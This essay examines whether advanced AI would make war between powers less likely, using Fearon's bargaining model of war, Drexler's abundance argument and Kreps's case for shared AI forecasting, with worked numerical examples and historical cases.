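# Arguments that advanced AI would make war between powers less likely

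## Why states fight wars that both would rather avoid

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economic, military and diplomatic work. Some writers argue that it would make war less likely between powers, meaning states or other organised actors able to wage large-scale war against their rivals. Machines that produce almost everything cheaply might leave little worth fighting over. Better intelligence and forecasting might keep governents out of wars they would lose, and AI negotiators might find compromises that human diplomats miss. Other writers expect economies to become too dependent on each other to separate, or weapons to favour the defender. Critics answer that the same technology could make war cheaper or more tempting. Weighing these claims requires some theory of what causes war.

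Most formal research on the subject now uses the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would prefer, since fighting destroys value. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how it displaced an older and more intuitive picture of states seeking victory. The standard statement of the model is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon set out both the puzzle of why states fight despite these losses and the main answers to it. Researchers have since applied the approach to AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts game-theoretic models of this kind to states competing for powerful AI, and Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people.

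### The puzzle and a worked example

Wars are costly, yet they recur. Every war ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over. If they had agreed to that division beforehand, both would have been better off, because they would have avoided the deaths and expense of fighting. This is true even when the winner considers the war worthwhile. Fearon asks why the two governments did not reach such an agreement in advance.

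Several familiar explanations do not show why states fight wars that both would rather avoid. Under anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, nothing prevents a government from using force, but this gives it no reason to choose a more destructive method over a less destructive one. The idea that states fight when each expects its gains to exceed its losses is also incomplete, since a deal could give each side its expected gains without the losses of war.

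Suppose that powers A and B both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war does 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 50 to war, and B prefers any division that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and this set of divisions is called the bargaining range. In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, A wins with probability p, and war does damage a to A and b to B, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total damage from the war, which is 20 in the example.

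A change in relative strength moves the range of settlements both sides would accept but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8 and both governments knew it, A's share in those settlements would run from 70 to 90. A would get a better settlement, and B would have no more reason to fight than before.

Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of what the states are disputing, so two states with little to gain from each other face a high cost even if a war would do modest damage. If the territory were worth only 20 and war still cost each side 10, fighting would be worth 2 to A and −2 to B, and B would rather give up the whole territory than fight. If the territory were worth 1,000, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war would cover only 2 per cent of it.

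The result needs three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they do not know it. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). And the prize must be divisible finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

### Private information

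Now suppose the two governments disagree about the odds. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A values war at 80 − 10 = 70 and will accept nothing less. B puts its own chance at 0.6, so it values war at 60 − 10 = 50 and will leave A at most 50. No share satisfies both, even though the war would be as destructive as before.

Mild disagreement still leaves a range of settlements that both sides would accept. If A's estimate were 0.65 and B's 0.55, A would want at least 55 and B would concede up to 65. The range disappears once the gap between the estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined costs of war. In the first case, that product is 40 and the combined costs are 20.

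Two fully rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of how a war would go. On Fearon's account, any difference between their estimates must therefore come from private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve and the other does not. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know and settling, but each also wants good terms for itself and so has a reason to bluff. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide its plans to keep the advantage of surprise.

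Private information can lead to war even when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 10. It would cost B either 10 or 40, but only B knows which, and A thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 70, B gives way in either case. If A demands all 100, B gives way if its costs are 40, because war is then worth nothing to it, but fights if its costs are 10, which leaves A with an expected 50. The larger demand is worth 75 to A on average, while the smaller one guarantees 70, so a rational A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

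B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would make the same announcement if they were high. Fearon proves more generally that, unless A chooses its demands at random, costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, are more informative because a government unwilling to fight would hesitate to send them. But they can also make war more likely.

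His historical cases illustrate the mechanism. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning. Three days earlier their own foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not use that knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

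Uncertainty about an opponent's strength or aims explains some wars poorly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, continuing long after the fighters must have learned each other's strength. He also doubts that uncertainty explains why Britain fought in 1939. British leaders made repeated concessions during the years when they were uncertain about Hitler's aims. On Powell's reading, they went to war because, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that they understood him and concluded that they could not give him what he wanted.

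### Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

A commitment problem arises when a deal could prevent war, but one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. This can arise even when the two sides agree about the odds of winning and understand each other's motives. The leading example is preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. To avoid an attack while it is weak, the rising state would promise to keep its future demands modest. But once it is stronger, it will have reason to demand more, and no court can hold it to its promise.

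In Fearon's analysis, a declining state may fear the peace it would have to accept after the balance of power shifted, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power grow and worried about Russian policy in the Balkans ten years later. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that nobody had reason to propose one. Fearon thinks this fear did not cause the war by itself but made German leaders more willing to risk it. Powell finds that the danger depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size, because bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the surplus the states could share by avoiding war.

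An advantage to striking first can also make a peaceful settlement hard to keep. In the example of the territory worth 100, if A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first but only 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking. B wins with probability 0.55 when it strikes first, so it needs 45 and can leave A no more than 55. Both would prefer a split of 60 to 40 to a war in which they mobilised together, but each would do better still by striking first, so neither could trust the other to keep to the split. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war alone. More commonly, they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make bluffing and mistrust more likely to lead to war.

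A concession can also fail to settle a dispute if it makes the other side stronger and so better able to demand more. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. One of the government's main reasons for refusing was that Stalin might use the new position to press for more.

Fearon lists indivisible stakes, such as a throne or a holy place that cannot be shared, as a third possible cause of war. He gives them little weight because most disputes involve many issues, and a state that loses on one can be compensated with money or with concessions on another. Princes once bought and sold provinces, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. The quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War might in principle have ended with two candidates alternating every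 few years, but convention and domestic politics ruled that out.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. If A and B cannot split the territory, they can draw lots for it, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. Both sides therefore have a better option than war even here, but the loser of the draw can refuse the result and fight. The logic is convincing, though it does not explain why people treat some places as non-negotiable. Later theorists have added more mechanisms, and the survey article *The bargaining theory of war and peace* counts close to a dozen distinct rationalist sources of war that they have modelled.

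### Causes outside the model

Fearon's model assumes that a state behaves like a single rational person who suffers the losses from his own wars. Fearon acknowledges that many real wars have other causes, but he sets them aside to see why wars would still happen without them.

One reason is that leaders rarely bear all the harm a war does to their country. If a war does damage worth 10 to country A but only 2 to the people who decide on it, the smallest share they will accept rises from 50 to 58, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks by more than a third. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) found evidence that such incentives matter by comparing members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had draft-age daughters during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son made members 7 to 11 percentage points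 less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered when the son became too old to serve. Voting on a draft is different from deciding to attack, but it is hard to see what other than the members' personal stake would explain the difference in votes.

Leaders also misjudge the odds even when an opponent hides nothing. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true about 58 per cent of the time. These were quick survey answers rather than careful intelligence assessments, and two minutes of training reduced the error. Still, both sides in a dispute can easily be overconfident at once, as with the 0.8 and 0.4 in the example.

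Historical work suggests that leaders often misjudge or ignore the information they have, which is a worse problem than a lack of data. *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) found that in the case of Iraq, the governments in Washington and Baghdad had each deluded themselves, and that private information was not an important barrier to a deal. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) examined 88 interstate uses of armed force since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders often ignored relevant information that was available to them. Such judgements benefit from hindsight, and Lebow accepts that some errors became visible only afterwards, but even Fearon made an observation that supports his view. If private information about military strength were a major cause of war, a government facing a stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent is stronger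 than it had thought. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis.

Ideology, honour and revenge raise a different difficulty, because they change what the parties want. A government that fights for a faith or a national mission may regard the usual concessions as worthless. Revenge can make the fighting itself attractive. If the people of A valued vengeance on B at 25, war would be worth 75 to them, more than the 70 that B would concede, so war could break out without any misunderstanding. Honour is often a matter of standing, which is a positional good. People value it for their rank relative to others, so it cannot increase for everyone at once.

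States may fight more often for standing or revenge than for security or material gain. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, coded the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states aspiring to that rank. Standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62 wars and revenge in another 11. He attributed 19 to security and only 8 to material interest, most of those 8 in the eighteenth century. These counts depend on one scholar's reading of mixed motives, and including secondary motives raises the figure for standing. Even a much lower figure would be hard to explain if states fought mainly over wealth.

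None of these causes reliably produces war. Christopher Blattman of the University of Chicago, in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, observes that incompetent leaders and old hatreds are just as common in rivalries that stay peaceful. The European leaders who failed in 1914 had got through a series of crises in the previous fifteen years. He attributes the Russian invasion of Ukraine to an unaccountable ruler with nationalist ambitions and poor information, at a moment when Ukraine's growing strength made delay look disadvantageous. *War Is in the Error Term* argues formally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, which leaves the outbreak of any particular war partly to chance. A claim about AI and war is therefore a claim about probabilities, which a single war or peaceful decade could not settle.

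### What each argument for peace would change

Each of the main arguments that advanced AI favours peace concerns a different quantity in the model. Except where the table gives other figures, the effects below assume that the territory is worth 100, A's chance of winning is 0.6, and war costs each side 10.

| Argument | Quantity | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance leaves little to fight over | Value of the prize | At a value of 20, B would yield the whole territory sooner than fight |
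| Better information ends miscalculation | Disagreement about the odds | Estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 leave no deal; a shared estimate of 0.6 restores the range of 50 to 70 |
| AI negotiators can settle any dispute | Skill in finding a deal | The range stays at 50 to 70, and the two sides are likelier to settle inside it |
| Trade makes war too costly | Cost of war | At costs of 25 each, the range widens to 35 to 85 |
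| Defence outpaces attack | Attacker's chance of winning | If A wins with probability 0.5 as attacker and 0.7 as defender, the range widens to 40 to 80 |

Higher costs of war can make a settlement possible even when governments disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.4. If war costs each side 25, A would accept as little as 55 and B would concede as much as 65, so they could settle anywhere in between. When no settlement is acceptable to both sides, even a skilled mediator cannot find one until something else changes.

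AI could also change several quantities at once and in opposite directions. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) makes this point about military automation. Perfect agreement about today's odds would not reassure a state that expects its rival to be far stronger next year. Lowering the value of the territory would not guarantee more room for a deal either. If abundance halves that value to 50 and automated forces halve the cost of war to 5 for each side, A's acceptable shares run from 25 to 35, which is 50 to 70 per cent of the territory, exactly as before.

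## The claim that abundance leaves little to fight over

Growth does not make peace more likely if it lowers both the value of the prize and the losses from fighting. Anyone who expects abundance to prevent wars therefore has to explain why fighting would become a worse choice than it is now. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offers an explanation in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

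### Drexler's argument

Drexler begins with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so that one can gain only what the other loses. If the total instead grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to be greedy. If it grows a thousandfold, he argues, the difference between getting 50 per cent and getting 90 per cent looks small from where the two actors stand today. Securing a substantial share matters most. Trying to take much more would provoke resistance and put that share at risk, so each does better to seek a division that the other will accept as reasonably fair.

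In an earlier talk on *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Drexler pointed out that after growth on this scale, one side could take most of the total and everyone would still be far better off than before. For example, if A and B each hold 0.5 and the total grows from 1 to 1,000, A could take 900 and B's holding would still grow 200-fold, from 0.5 to 100.

He does not claim that this would end war. Competition for resources is only one cause of conflict in his account, and he thinks the religious, ethnic and other quarrels it helped to create would outlast it. The argument also works only if decision-makers expect the growth, because otherwise they would have no reason to change their behaviour.

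### Testing the argument with numbers

Drexler represents diminishing returns with logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This assumption does not support his conclusion by itself, because growth does not shrink the gain from taking a larger share. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total multiplies a power's wealth by 1.8, which adds ln(1.8), or about 0.59, to its utility both before and after thousandfold growth.

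Drexler answers this point in a footnote. He compares someone who receives $100,000 a year and might double it with the same person about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. Under the logarithmic formula, the two doublings are equally valuable, yet most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that people value outcomes from their position at the time they choose.

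This is psychologically plausible, but it depends on governments making one decision before the growth arrives. Drexler acknowledges that a series of smaller decisions would be different, and governments seem more likely to face that. Once a country had become a hundred times richer, its leaders would judge the next tenfold increase against their new wealth, and half of the total might no longer feel like a windfall.

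A stronger version of the argument assumes that the loser of a war forfeits the growth. Suppose A and B are equally rich. If they keep the peace, they share the enlarged total equally. If they fight, the winner takes 90 per cent of it and the loser is left with what it has now. With thousandfold growth, peace multiplies each power's wealth by 1,000, which is worth 6.91 on the logarithmic scale. Victory multiplies it by 1,800, which is worth 7.50, and defeat adds nothing. Fighting therefore makes sense only for a power whose chance of winning exceeds 6.91 ÷ 7.50, or about 92 per cent. If the total grows only by half, the threshold falls to ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.7), or about 41 per cent.

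With even odds, each power would therefore fight in the second case but not the first. After thousandfold growth, each would accept as little as 2 per cent of the total to avoid war, so the bargaining range would run from 2 to 98 per cent.

The table shows how likely victory would have to be to justify a war under other assumptions. Linear utility, in which every extra unit is worth as much as the last, fits a power that can always use more.

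| Value of wealth | What the loser keeps | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Its present holding | 41% | 92% |
| Logarithmic | 10% of the enlarged total | 73% | 73% |
| Linear | Its present holding | 29% | 56% |
| Linear | 10% of the enlarged total | 50% | 50% |

If the loser keeps a tenth of the enlarged total, growth makes no difference to the decision. If the loser instead keeps its present holding of 0.5, the figures for growth by half are inconsistent, because the winner's 90 per cent of 1.5 is 1.35, which leaves only 0.15. The two holdings fit within the total only once it has grown fivefold, when the logarithmic threshold is 73 per cent. The realistic effect of further growth is therefore to raise the threshold from 73 to 92 per cent, and that rise comes entirely from the assumption that defeat costs a power nearly all its gains.

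This makes the stronger version an argument about what states could lose in a war rather than what they could win. Destruction can deter even a state that is certain of victory. If war destroys more than 44 per cent of the enlarged total, the winner's 90 per cent of what remains is worth less than the half it would have had in peace. But the same would be true in a poor world if war destroyed the same proportion, and an economy capable of enormous growth might recover quickly. If output doubled every year, a war that halved it would set the survivors back by about a year.

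Satiation, which Drexler lists as an additional factor, supports his argument more strongly than logarithmic utility does. If wealth beyond some level adds almost nothing to people's lives, then in a rich enough world, having nine-tenths of the total is worth almost no more than having half, while the lives lost in a war would still matter as much as before.

### The motives behind past wars

Even a complete end to material scarcity would prevent only the wars that scarcity causes. In his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow coded the motives of states that started wars since 1648, some of which had more than one. In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), standing makes up 58 per cent of the 107 motives he recorded and material interest only 7 per cent.

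Lebow tried not to favour his own theory. Where historians seriously disagreed about a war, he recorded several motives. For the First World War he gave security and standing equal weight, although he thinks standing mattered more. His categories may still understate the importance of wealth. He would class a war under standing if a ruler seized a rich province to win recognition as a great power, even if the province's taxes paid for the ruler's next campaign.

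One pattern in the data supports Drexler. Lebow places six of nine wars for material interest in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when governments believed that the world's wealth was finite. (Elsewhere he gives the total as eight.) In his account, such wars almost ended once political elites learned that trade, machinery and the division of labour could increase wealth. As in Drexler's mechanism, the expectation of growth changed what governments thought worth fighting for. But this also suggests that much of the benefit has already arrived. By Lebow's count, standing was a motive in 17 of 31 twentieth-century wars and security in 10.

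The great powers were at war 71 per cent of the time in the eighteenth century but only 29 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1914, the first century of industrial growth. The First World War then broke out among some of the richest societies that had yet existed. Lebow attributes the declining usefulness of war mainly to changes in ideas rather than in material conditions. He found that very few of the 88 uses of force since 1945 in his later study had identifiable economic motives, and that many deprived the attacker of access to markets, technology and capital.

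### Oil and other resources

If states fight over scarce goods, they should fight over oil, because modern armies and economies depend on it. Emily Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth*, re-examined a century of conflicts and concluded that countries do not start major wars to acquire it. In the book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she identifies one invasion that came close to being such a war, Iraq's attack on Kuwait in 1990, and fewer than twenty minor clashes. Germany and Japan did fight for oil during the Second World War, but only after going to war for other reasons. States refrained from oil wars whether a barrel cost less than $10 or more than $145.

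Meierding explains this restraint by the difficulty and risk of taking oil. An attacker has to invade, control a hostile population and face retaliation from other states, and it may scare off the companies whose money and skills keep the wells running. Most governments can buy oil instead. She notes a similar pattern for water, over which Aaron Wolf found no wars and only seven skirmishes between 1918 and 1994. The University of Oslo took the same view of oil in *Olje er sjelden årsaken til krig* ("Oil is rarely the cause of war"; forskning.no, 2026). If trade already gives states an easier way to obtain resources, there are few resource wars for AI-driven abundance to prevent.

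Other researchers give resources a larger role. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1921 study by Bakeless, who argued that 14 of the 20 major wars between 1878 and 1918 had significant economic causes. The paper also gives the example of the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for deposits of guano, a valuable fertiliser. Meierding accepts that empires once conquered territory for gold, spices and iron, but argues that by the time oil became valuable enough to fight over, nationalism and new norms against conquest had made such seizures much harder. She also warns that a correlation between oil and conflict doesn't show whether people fought for oil or just happened to fight where there was oil.

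Whether abundance makes a resource less tempting to seize depends on how demand responds to price. Acemoglu and colleagues model a country that can either buy an exhaustible resource from its neighbour or invade. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If it is below 1, as most estimates for oil are, scarcity raises the total value of the remaining stock and strengthens the incentive to invade. Competing firms make this worse because none considers how its sales affect the risk of war. When they expect an invasion, they extract faster, which increases scarcity and makes the war come sooner.

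Whether abundance leaves less to fight over depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the supply cuts the price to a hundredth and the total value to a tenth, so cheap substitutes for oil or fresh water would leave much less worth seizing. At an elasticity of 2, ten times the supply more than triples the total value. Demand for electricity and computing power might behave like this if AI systems kept finding profitable uses for them. Abundance would then make power stations and chip factories more valuable targets, although a conqueror might not be able to profit from them.

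Recent American action in Venezuela poses a difficulty for Meierding's argument. A three-week naval quarantine halted most of the country's oil exports, according to *A Credible Path to Political Stability Is Indispensable*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. The United States then captured President Nicolás Maduro and declared that it was running the country, and President Trump said American companies would invest billions in the oil industry. In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) argues that the Trump administration miscalculated the costs. In late August the two governments completed what Trump called the biggest oil deal in history, which Ziemer and Johnston (2026) discuss in *A New U.S.-Venezuelan Oil Partnership*.

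This was much smaller than a war between powers, and one case does not overturn a century of restraint. But the United States was already the world's largest oil producer and one of its richest countries, and its government still wanted control of more oil.

### Goods that growth cannot supply

Standing, the most common motive in Lebow's data, is a positional good, so growth cannot increase its supply. If two powers care only about their shares of world power, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent is worth the same to either of them however rich they become. A war that destroyed half of everything would take away nothing they valued if it hurt both equally, because their shares would not change. Two powers that cared only about rank would therefore have no common interest in avoiding the destruction of war. Real governments also care about lives and comfort, which makes a peaceful deal possible,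 but the more weight they give to rank, the fewer deals both would accept.

Drexler accepts part of this objection. He thinks vast wealth could ease rivalry to some degree, because everyone could have a high standard of living even if large inequalities remained. But he thinks the desire for power over other people would still be a problem.

Lebow is more hopeful about standing, though his reasons have little to do with abundance. He argues that states can now seek status through prosperity, foreign aid or other contributions to international life, citing Scandinavia, Canada and Japan as examples. He also argues that the 2003 invasion of Iraq damaged American standing. In later work, however, he concludes that the great powers, which include the states most likely to lead in advanced AI, have on the whole not yet recognised that war no longer brings status.

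AI might allow a country to grow more food on less land, but no technology can reproduce the value of a place like Jerusalem. Meierding includes the symbolic assets of disputed territory among the things countries actually fight over, along with national pride, political independence, hegemonic ambition and fears for survival.

States can sometimes settle such disputes by offering compensation on another issue, as Fearon observed. Abundance gives the buyer more to offer, but a richer seller needs a larger payment. If a holy place is worth 0.5 to its owner on the logarithmic scale, buying it means raising the owner's wealth by about 65 per cent, however rich the owner already is. If the owner has all the wealth it wants, no payment will be enough. Having enough wealth would therefore make states less greedy for more, but it would make other disputes harder to settle with money.

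Some goals can never be fully satisfied. A government might want as many people as possible to live under its religion, or want to settle as much of space as it could reach. More resources would always serve such a goal, so linear utility describes it better than logarithmic utility. After thousandfold growth, with even odds and defeat still costing the loser its gains, a power with such a goal would demand at least 45 per cent of the total. Two such powers could agree only on divisions that gave each between 45 and 55 per cent. If just one had an unlimited goal and the other had logarithmic utility, the second would still settle for 2 per cent, so the range of acceptable divisions would stay wide. Conflict becomes much harder to avoid when both powers have unlimited goals and want the same resources.

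It is hard to predict how common such goals would be. People with very different worldviews now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this agreement is not a good reason to expect their deeper values to converge. Wealth is useful for almost any purpose, so powers that all want more of it today could still disagree about what to do with a thousand times as much.

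### Abundance that arrives unequally

Drexler's comparison assumes that both powers expect a large gain from peace. Suppose instead that A develops advanced AI first, and B expects peace to make it only ten times richer. B would then hold 5 out of a total of 1,000 under peace, while victory would still bring it 900. If B's utility is logarithmic and defeat would return it to its present holding, B would have reason to fight with any chance of winning above ln(10) ÷ ln(1,800), or about 31 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when the two powers shared the growth equally.

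A could reduce this danger by raising B's share from 5 to 50, which would cost A less than 5 per cent of its wealth and lift B's threshold to about 61 per cent. The best reason to think that abundance could help is that a rich power can make a rival much better off at little cost to itself. B would still have to believe that the payments would continue once A had become far stronger, and fear of a faster-growing rival can cause war even when everyone is growing richer.

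Resentment may matter as much as poverty. Lebow describes inequality between states, and its psychological effects, as a powerful cause of conflict. A tenfold gain would look enormous today, but a country might find it humiliating if its neighbour gained a thousandfold. Drexler also leaves aside the deep disruption he expects from any great technological advance, so his model does not cover the years when some countries, or groups within them, would be losing ground.

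### An observation that would test the claim

Researchers could test the claim by comparing disputes over goods that AI makes plentiful with disputes over things it cannot make more plentiful. They would record what each side demanded at the start of every armed dispute involving a power whose economy AI was expanding rapidly. If the claim is right, demands for fuel, minerals and farmland should become rarer, especially where prices have fallen most, and armed disputes should become less frequent overall. If material demands declined but governments fought just as often over rank or symbolic territory, the claim would be wrong even though scarcity had largely ended.

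Drexler's argument depends on what governments expect, so it can be tested before enormous growth arrives. If he is right, governments that come to expect such growth should compete less fiercely for resources even before it happens. The American pursuit of Venezuelan oil would be strong evidence against the argument only if the officials behind it already expected growth on that scale.

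## The claim that better information ends miscalculation

Abundance might change what a war is worth, but two governments can still fight if each expects to win. In the territory example, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put it at 0.4, which left no deal that both would accept. AI forecasts could make a deal possible by bringing the two estimates closer. The forecasts would not have to be right. If A's true chance were 0.5 but both governments believed it was 0.6, they could still settle and never learn of the error.

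### Kreps's case for shared forecasts

The political scientist Sarah Kreps develops this idea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can reason, learn and plan for itself across many fields. Kreps thinks forecasting matters more than faster targeting and deadlier weapons, the subjects of much of the debate about AGI and security. A government considering a blockade or sanctions could use AGI to model the economic damage, the political effects at home and abroad, and the chance of escalation through proxies.

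Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack assumes it is for attack and arms in response. It may also strike early for fear of facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps believes that most crises escalate because the two sides misread each other, and that they would misread each other less often if they used similar simulations. She considers uniformity, which people often complain AI brings to writing and art, an advantage here because governments with incompatible aims might still agree about what would happen if they fought.

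Kreps regards a single system under United Nations control as politically and technically implausible. Governments and companies would instead build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, enter assumptions and report results. They could take part without giving up control.

She argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when rivals know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close the others are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore favors fast development over slow, secret development, as long as governments can follow each other's test results and computing power. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, considers speed itself a danger because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

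Kreps estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so on her timeline the dangerous period could last a generation. She also accepts that a state could lose by being open while its rival stayed secretive, and that governments might rely too heavily on a system with flawed assumptions. In the example of the territory, a shared mistake about who would win might do no harm. But if two governments both wrongly believed that a blockade would not provoke retaliation, their agreement would make war more likely.

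### Whether mutual optimism can cause war

Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. They have argued for almost twenty years about whether mutual optimism can cause war between rational governments.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that two rational states cannot end up at war just because each expects to win, and illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the one with the higher number gains 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. She would beat three of Bob's possible numbers and lose to only two, but Bob would decline with a 1, 2 or 3. If he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice can do no better than tie. So neither should play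 with a 4. Once both know that, neither should play with a 5 either. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so they never play.

Rational governments should reason in the same way. A should lower its estimate of 0.8 when it learns that B, which has information of its own, is also willing to fight. The proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can always choose a settlement instead.

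Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that these assumptions let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. If a government could prevent an attack just by continuing to talk, it would never need to concede anything. They return to the usual bargaining model, in which one side makes an offer and the other can reject it and go to war.

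The argument resembles the earlier case in which only B knew its own costs, but here only B knows how strong its army is. War costs each side 10, and B would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong B would therefore accept no less than 50 of the 100 at stake, while a weak B would accept 20. If A offers 50, it keeps the other 50 and avoids war. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak but gets a war worth only 30 when B is strong. Offering 20 gives A more on average whenever A thinks B is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong. If A makes that offer and B is in fact strong, B refuses and war breaks out.

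Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that this is not mutual optimism, because only B has private information. They find that when either side can start a war, one optimistic government is enough to create a risk of war, and war can break out even if neither is optimistic. They also show that when both sides are optimistic but still at peace, giving one of them full information can lead to war.

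Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, explains how rational enemies could both remain optimistic. A government might fight because it has favourable intelligence about its chances, or because it cares enough about the dispute to accept bad odds, and its enemy cannot tell which. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but were resolved to fight anyway. German leaders therefore did not need to treat the mobilisation as evidence of Russian strength.

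This dispute is partly about definitions, but it affects what AI forecasts could achieve. If rational governments already learn from each other's willingness to fight, forecasts would help most where officials are overconfident, as the surveyed NATO officials were. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, forecasts could also help a rational A by revealing whether B is strong.

### Forecasts that are only fairly good

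With a perfect forecast of B's strength, A would always offer just enough to avoid war, but an imperfect forecast can make war more likely than no forecast. Suppose A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to be strong, so it offers 50 and B accepts. A then acquires an AI system that classifies B correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the system classifies B as weak, the chance that B is strong falls to about 37 per cent, and A cuts its offer to 20. If B is in fact strong, it refuses the offer and fights.

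The probability of such a war rises from zero to 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2). A would still want to use the system, because its average return increases from 50 to about 54.

The table gives the probability of war for two starting points. If A begins at 50 per cent, it is already making the risky offer, and a better forecast makes it more careful.

| Accuracy of A's forecast | A first thinks B is 70% likely to be strong | A first thinks B is 50% likely to be strong |
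|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 0% | 50% |
| 65% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 14% | 10% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |

This is another reason to worry about the period before very capable AI arrives. Kreps fears that governments will know too little about each other's progress, but a cautious government could also become more willing to gamble as its own forecasts improve.

### The limits of prediction

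Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, expects several limits to apply to any AI, however capable. A general can choose between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no system could know the result before he gives the order. AI also could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Fearon compares this with predicting next week's lottery numbers or the weather in Beijing on a particular day months ahead.

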